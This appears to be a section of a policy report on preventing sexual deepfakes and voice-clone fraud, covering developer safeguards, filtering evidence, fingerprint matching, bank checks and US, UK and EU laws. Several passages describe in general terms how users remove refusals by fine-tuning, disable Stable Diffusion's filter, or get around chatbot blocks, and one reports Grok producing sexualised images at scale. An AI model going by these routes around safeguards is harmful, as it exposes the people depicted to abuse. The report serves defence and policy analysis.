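Combining watermarks, metadata, developers' logs and detectors works least well against people who run open-weight models on their own computers. They can leave out the watermark and the metadata, and no developer has a log of what they make. Sellers of nudify apps also have little reason to add any of these. Without those safeguards, only detectors remain, which are less dependable and do worst on generators missing from their training data.

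## What can developers, platforms and governments do to prevent the harm?

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can stop many people from making abusive images, but they lose most of that control once anyone can download the model. The simplest defence against impostors is to call the person back on a known number. The US, the UK and the EU now have laws against sexual deepfakes, and since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned the tools that make them. Nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still online that day. The Report describes the options but recommends no policy.

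### Safeguards on a company's own servers

A developer can start by removing sexual pictures from the training data, so that the model never learns to produce realistic naked bodies. If users request pictures through a chatbot, the developer can also train the chatbot to refuse abusive requests. Testers write examples of these requests, and the developer adjusts the chatbot's weights until it reliably refuses them.

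Other safeguards are outside the model. An input filter checks the user's request and any uploaded photograph, and an output filter checks the generated image before the user sees it. With vetted access, a company offers its riskiest features only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

These measures can make up for one another's failures. For example, if someone describes a naked person without using any blocked word, the output filter can still recognise the picture. The Report rates content filters as very effective at reducing misuse, but adds that people who deliberately attack safeguards still succeed at a high rate. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google both block requests to show a person naked, but that users can get around these blocks.

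*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies' choices affect misuse. One example is DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022 and kept on its own servers. OpenAI filtered the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make fake nudes of particular people.

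Keeping a model on company servers does not help prevent harm if the company sets loose limits. xAI runs Grok on its own servers, yet Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour at the peak of the scandal in January 2026.

Voice-cloning companies could require proof that the speaker agrees, such as a live recording of the speaker reading a particular sentence, because a fraudster can easily tick a box that claims consent. In 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports found that four of the six voice-cloning services it examined had no technical check that the speaker had agreed.

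### Why safeguards do not survive a download

Filters are separate programs, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off by editing the code that ran the model.

A learned refusal is part of the model's weights and takes more work to remove. Users can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of what they want. The developer cannot see this happen or close the user's account. The Report notes that hosting sites can delete their copies of a model, which stops many casual offenders but not people who have already saved it.

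Removing sexual pictures from the training data is more durable, because users then need suitable pictures, computing power and some skill to teach the model what it never learned. The Report cites research in which this kind of filtering prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. That research was on language models and dangerous biological knowledge, so the ratio may differ for pictures.

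Developers can also use "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose a particular ability. Users can partly reverse the effects of most current methods. Kamachee and colleagues describe a newer method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images, each a small adjustment of the model's weights, though a determined user could continue for longer.

The Report lists expense, errors and damage to the quality of the dataset as drawbacks of filtering, and a crude filter could remove medical pictures and works of art. A narrow filter may fail because a model that has learned what children and naked adults look like may be able to combine the two, even if its developer removed every known abuse image.

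### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

The best evidence on filtering comes from Stable Diffusion, because Stability AI changed the model's training data between versions. Kamachee and colleagues searched for each version on Civitai, a website where people share adapted models and pictures made with them.

| Version | Sexual images in training data | Search results for sexual images | Adapted models tagged as sexual | Sexual models for each non-sexual one |
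|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (August 2022) | Little filtering | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x (November 2022) | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Not disclosed | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The fall from 37,075 sexual models to 186 exaggerates the filter's effect, because people made few adapted models of any kind from version 2.x. The ratios of sexual to non-sexual models imply about 930 non-sexual models for version 2.x and about 76,000 for version 1.x. The ratio accounts for this difference in popularity, and it fell by about 60%.

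Even the ratio may not isolate the filter's effect. Users also complained that version 2.0 was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design may have contributed. But some users abandoned the version because it could not produce nudity, so the filter caused part of its unpopularity.

The comparison shows that filtering can make a model much less useful for making sexual images. It does not show that people made fewer fake nudes, since anyone who wanted them could keep using version 1.x. The backlash also shows why a company might hesitate to filter. Stability AI appears to have resumed training on sexual images for SDXL.

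### Ten video models

Kamachee and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in video. They chose the ten families of open-weight video models with more than 10,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models. They counted how often each family's name appeared in three sexual and three non-sexual forums on Reddit, and repeated the search on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models.

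Two of the ten families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86% of the results in the sexual forums, compared with 40% in the other forums. Wan 2.x also accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, but it made up 91% of the non-sexual videos there too, so its dominance on that site mostly reflects its general popularity.

These are counts of search results, and a forum post that mentions a model may be a complaint about it. The researchers also assume that people use the same models for nonconsensual sexual videos of real people as for sexual videos in general. This is plausible, but they could not test it.

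The ten developers published very little about safeguards. None reported using unlearning, releasing models in stages, or testing what a model could do after users had fine-tuned it on sexual material. Alibaba wrote one sentence about filtering sexual content out of Wan's training data. Given how people use Wan, either the filter was weak or users easily trained the model on what had been filtered out, but Alibaba gave too little detail to tell which. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

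### Restraint when other models are available

Kamachee and colleagues defend filtering new models against the objection that it achieves little because nobody can recall the unfiltered ones. They argue that small obstacles still deter many people. They cite research on digital piracy, in which removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although the pirated copies remained online.

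Piracy is an imperfect comparison, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it instead, but there is no legal way to get a fake nude of a classmate. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how much abuse would fall. But many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill, and they are the most likely to give up if the tool is hard to find. The argument also applies less to new abilities. The unfiltered image models of 2022 could not turn a photograph into a convincing video, so the developers of video models could still decide whether to make that ability available.

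The case for releasing weights is still strong. The Report notes that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so people in poorer countries and small organisations depend on models they can download. They can adapt one to a minority language or to medical notes, and run it on their own computers without sending private data to a company. Outside researchers can also examine these models for flaws.

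Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge these benefits and do not propose banning open-weight models. Most of the benefits would remain if developers removed sexual images from the training data. The change would mainly disadvantage adults who want to make sexual images lawfully and with consent, because making those images requires nearly the same model abilities as making abusive ones.

### Websites that share adapted models

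In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai banned models designed to depict real people. Users organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules also prohibited such models, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Hawkins and colleagues had earlier found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity". If the two counts cover similar models, users re-uploaded only about 15% of them, so the ban made most harder to find, though other copies may circulate privately.

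In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms that often appear in the names of abusive models, such as "undress" and "teen", and found more than 29,000 models. Their terms also included "realistic" and "girl", which fit many harmless models, so the number of abusive ones could be far lower.

### Matching copies of a known image

Once someone has identified an abusive image, platforms can block copies of it by comparing digital fingerprints. StopNCII.org, a British-run service for adults, creates the fingerprint on the victim's device. Participating companies receive only the fingerprint, so the victim doesn't have to send the picture to anyone. NCMEC runs a similar service for images of people under 18.

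The victim needs a copy of the image to create a fingerprint, so people who have only heard that a fake exists can't use the scheme. Companies outside the scheme don't check for the fingerprint. Fingerprints are also better at stopping an old image from resurfacing than at stopping someone who keeps making new ones, because the method only finds copies of a file. An offender who feeds the same holiday photo into a nudify app again gets a new image with a new fingerprint.

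### Cutting off the sellers of nudify apps

In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that the largest nudify sites still rely on mainstream companies that could refuse to serve them, such as Google and Cloudflare, a company that helps websites stay online. Meta was showing advertisements for the platform behind one of these sites.

Search engines can also lead people to sites that the authorities have already closed. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, search results still listed pages on sites that no longer existed. The researchers propose that search engines remove every result from a site once authorities have seized it, and that app stores, payment companies and web hosts be legally required to check whom they serve.

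According to the audit's headline result, one in six women in the Parliament are "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Most of these cases are associations, such as a page that puts a politician's portrait beside a link to a nudify app. The researchers found manipulated sexual images online of eight members, all women, or about 3% of the women in the Parliament.

### Checks before a payment and refunds afterwards

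The Report calls society's own defences "societal resilience" and divides them into measures that resist a harm, absorb it, help people recover or adapt society for the future. For synthetic content, its examples are media literacy lessons, real-time detection, correction notices and liability laws. It finds little concrete evidence that any of them work against AI-related harm. Funding is also small. Microsoft and OpenAI's resilience fund, which pays for work on watermarks and public education, holds $2 million, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

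Calling back on a known number protects companies as well as families, and would have exposed the Arup fraud before the company sent any money. A company can require a call-back and a second person's approval before anyone pays a new account. Families can agree on a secret word, as the FBI advises. Little evidence exists on how many frauds these checks prevent, but they do not depend on anyone recognising a fake.

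Banks can delay a suspicious payment to give the customer time to speak to someone other than the fraudster. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

British banks must refund many fraud victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it split the cost, so both have a reason to look for fraud. They can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent. The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses, and only payments within the UK, so it would not have helped Arup. In the US, federal law generally protects customers when a thief makes the payment, but not when a fraudster persuades the customer to make it.

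Critics of refunds argue that people will take less care if they expect their money back. In 2025, the rule's first full calendar year, British losses to this kind of fraud rose, as those critics would expect, but losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell, so the figures are inconclusive. A refund also leaves the criminal with the money, so it prevents fraud only if the cost leads banks to stop more payments.

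The US Federal Trade Commission asked in September 2026 whether it should extend its rule against impersonating businesses and governments to platforms whose advertising systems help these scammers find victims.

### The main laws

| Law | What it bans or requires | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, criminal part | Publishing intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent | Anyone | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor |
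| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request | Websites and apps that mainly host users' content | Civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation |
| Sexual offences law in England and Wales | Sharing intimate images or deepfakes of adults without consent | Anyone | Two years in prison |
| Sexual offences law in England and Wales | Making an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or asking someone to make one | Anyone | Six months in prison and an unlimited fine |
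| EU AI Act, nudification ban | Supplying or using AI systems that make intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Companies and other organisations that supply or use AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, marking duty | Marking AI-generated content so that software can recognise it | Providers of generative AI | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

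### The US Take It Down Act

The criminal part of the Act took effect in May 2025, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. The duty covers deepfakes and copies of the same image, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), which reprints the FTC's advice to victims. If a platform misses the deadline, victims can report it to the FTC (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). In May 2026 the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

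An experiment from before the Act suggests why a legal deadline might matter. In 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. Within about a day, X removed all 25 images they reported as copyright violations. After three weeks, it had removed none of the 25 they reported as non-consensual nudity. US copyright law gave platforms a strong reason to act on complaints, but no federal law then did the same for intimate images. The experiment was small and covered only one platform, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

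Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that the Act will also lead platforms to delete lawful material. A platform can be penalised for leaving an abusive image up, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith, even without hearing from the uploader first. With 48 hours to decide, a cautious company may delete a news photograph or consensual pornography simply because someone complained.

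Supporters reply that the Act covers only intimate images, and that anyone requesting a removal must sign the request and state in good faith that the person shown did not consent. A platform can also restore a picture it removed by mistake, whereas an abusive image left online may spread further every hour. Counts of mistaken removals would show how serious the problem is.

The removal duty does little about nudify sites, because they deliver the picture privately to a customer. Some states have targeted the tools instead. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that people used to make deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it, arguing that it violates free speech. The technology writer Mike Masnick condemns nudify apps and Grok's behavior, but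 thinks the Minnesota law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional.

The free-expression objection is stronger against laws that target tools than against laws that ban publishing abusive images, because the same tool can also make pictures of people who consent. A law like Arkansas's partly answers this objection by punishing companies for lacking reasonable safeguards rather than for offering a tool that can produce nudity. But companies then have to guess which safeguards a court will consider reasonable.

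### Offences and removal in the UK

Sharing an intimate deepfake has been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024, and making one has been an offence since February 2026. Police therefore no longer have to prove that a suspect showed the image to anyone. The newer offence applies to images of adults, because making sexual images of children, including with software, was already a crime. Private creation is hard to discover, so most cases will probably begin when a victim finds the image or police seize a phone for another reason.

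Newly enacted UK rules also require platforms to remove AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, as in the US, according to Shultz and colleagues. When ministers announced the plan in February 2026, they said companies that failed to comply could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The government also announced in December 2025 that it would make it a crime to create or supply nudification tools, and chose its Crime and Policing Bill to do this.

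A British criminal law is hard to enforce directly against a seller who lives abroad. It can still deter people in the UK from using the service, and it gives British app stores, advertisers and banks a clear reason to refuse to deal with the seller.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

The ban is part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026 and gave companies until 2 December to comply. It covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexual activity without explicit consent.

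Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market for making abusive sexual material, or put one on the market without reasonable measures to prevent its creation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban therefore also covers general image generators and chatbots. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, adds that the abusive output must be reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, so a single unexpected result would not make a system illegal. An organisation that merely uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such material. The ban does not cover editing that neither exposes more of the body nor changes the sexual activity shown.

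*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. The European Commission's detailed guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply before they know exactly how the Commission interprets the rules.

A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by the international hotline network INHOPE, explains that the clause takes its definition of such material from a 2011 EU directive. Köver says that the clause covers synthetic material and has only very narrow exceptions, such as for law enforcement.

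National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce both bans, and anyone can complain to them or go to court, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency enforces them and received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI duties. Ireland's AI Office, which oversees many of the largest technology companies, had existed for five months when the ban began.

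On the first morning of the EU ban, Mantzarlis checked the ten most-visited nudify sites and could still open nine of them in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that the one that appeared to have closed operated under Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been targeted with deepfakes, told NewsIreland.EU that "a ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras".

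One morning is too short to judge the ban, and a site that remains online may have changed how it works. Mantzarlis therefore tested ten sites with a picture of an AI-generated person. No site rejected the picture for its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard seems to be a box that users tick to say they have consent.

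The test could not show that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the picture did not exist. Testing with a real person's photograph would risk committing the abuse the law forbids. Mantzarlis suggests regulators need either full access to how the sites process photographs or legal protection for tests with pictures donated by volunteers.

Many sellers are small and operate from outside the EU, where a fine may be impossible to collect. The Commission has responded by questioning the large companies that lead users to them. On the first day, it used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains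 that this law does not cover many nudify apps themselves, so the ban fills a gap. Unlike the rules in the US and the UK, neither law gives platforms a fixed deadline for removing an image.

The German group AlgorithmWatch warned during the negotiations against holding open-source developers liable for every misuse of their models by strangers. It argued that this would cripple independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. Köver says the final rules take account of this. Someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as if it were a new system. At least two of the sites Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Under this rule, the sites' operators would be responsible for any changes they had made to the model. Shultz and colleagues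 still want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models more fully.

The AI Act generally does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A pupil who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photo into a nude image therefore falls under national criminal law, which differs between countries. A separate EU directive requires all member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027.

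### The EU duty to mark AI-generated content

The AI Act also requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form software can read, such as a watermark or signed metadata. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Organisations that publish deepfakes must tell their audience that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire.

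It is too early to judge enforcement, but the duty should help most with content from large companies, which can afford to comply and have a reputation to protect. The duty is a greater burden for open-source developers, whose users can remove the mark. It makes hardly any difference to nudify apps, because making the image without consent is illegal whether or not it carries a mark.
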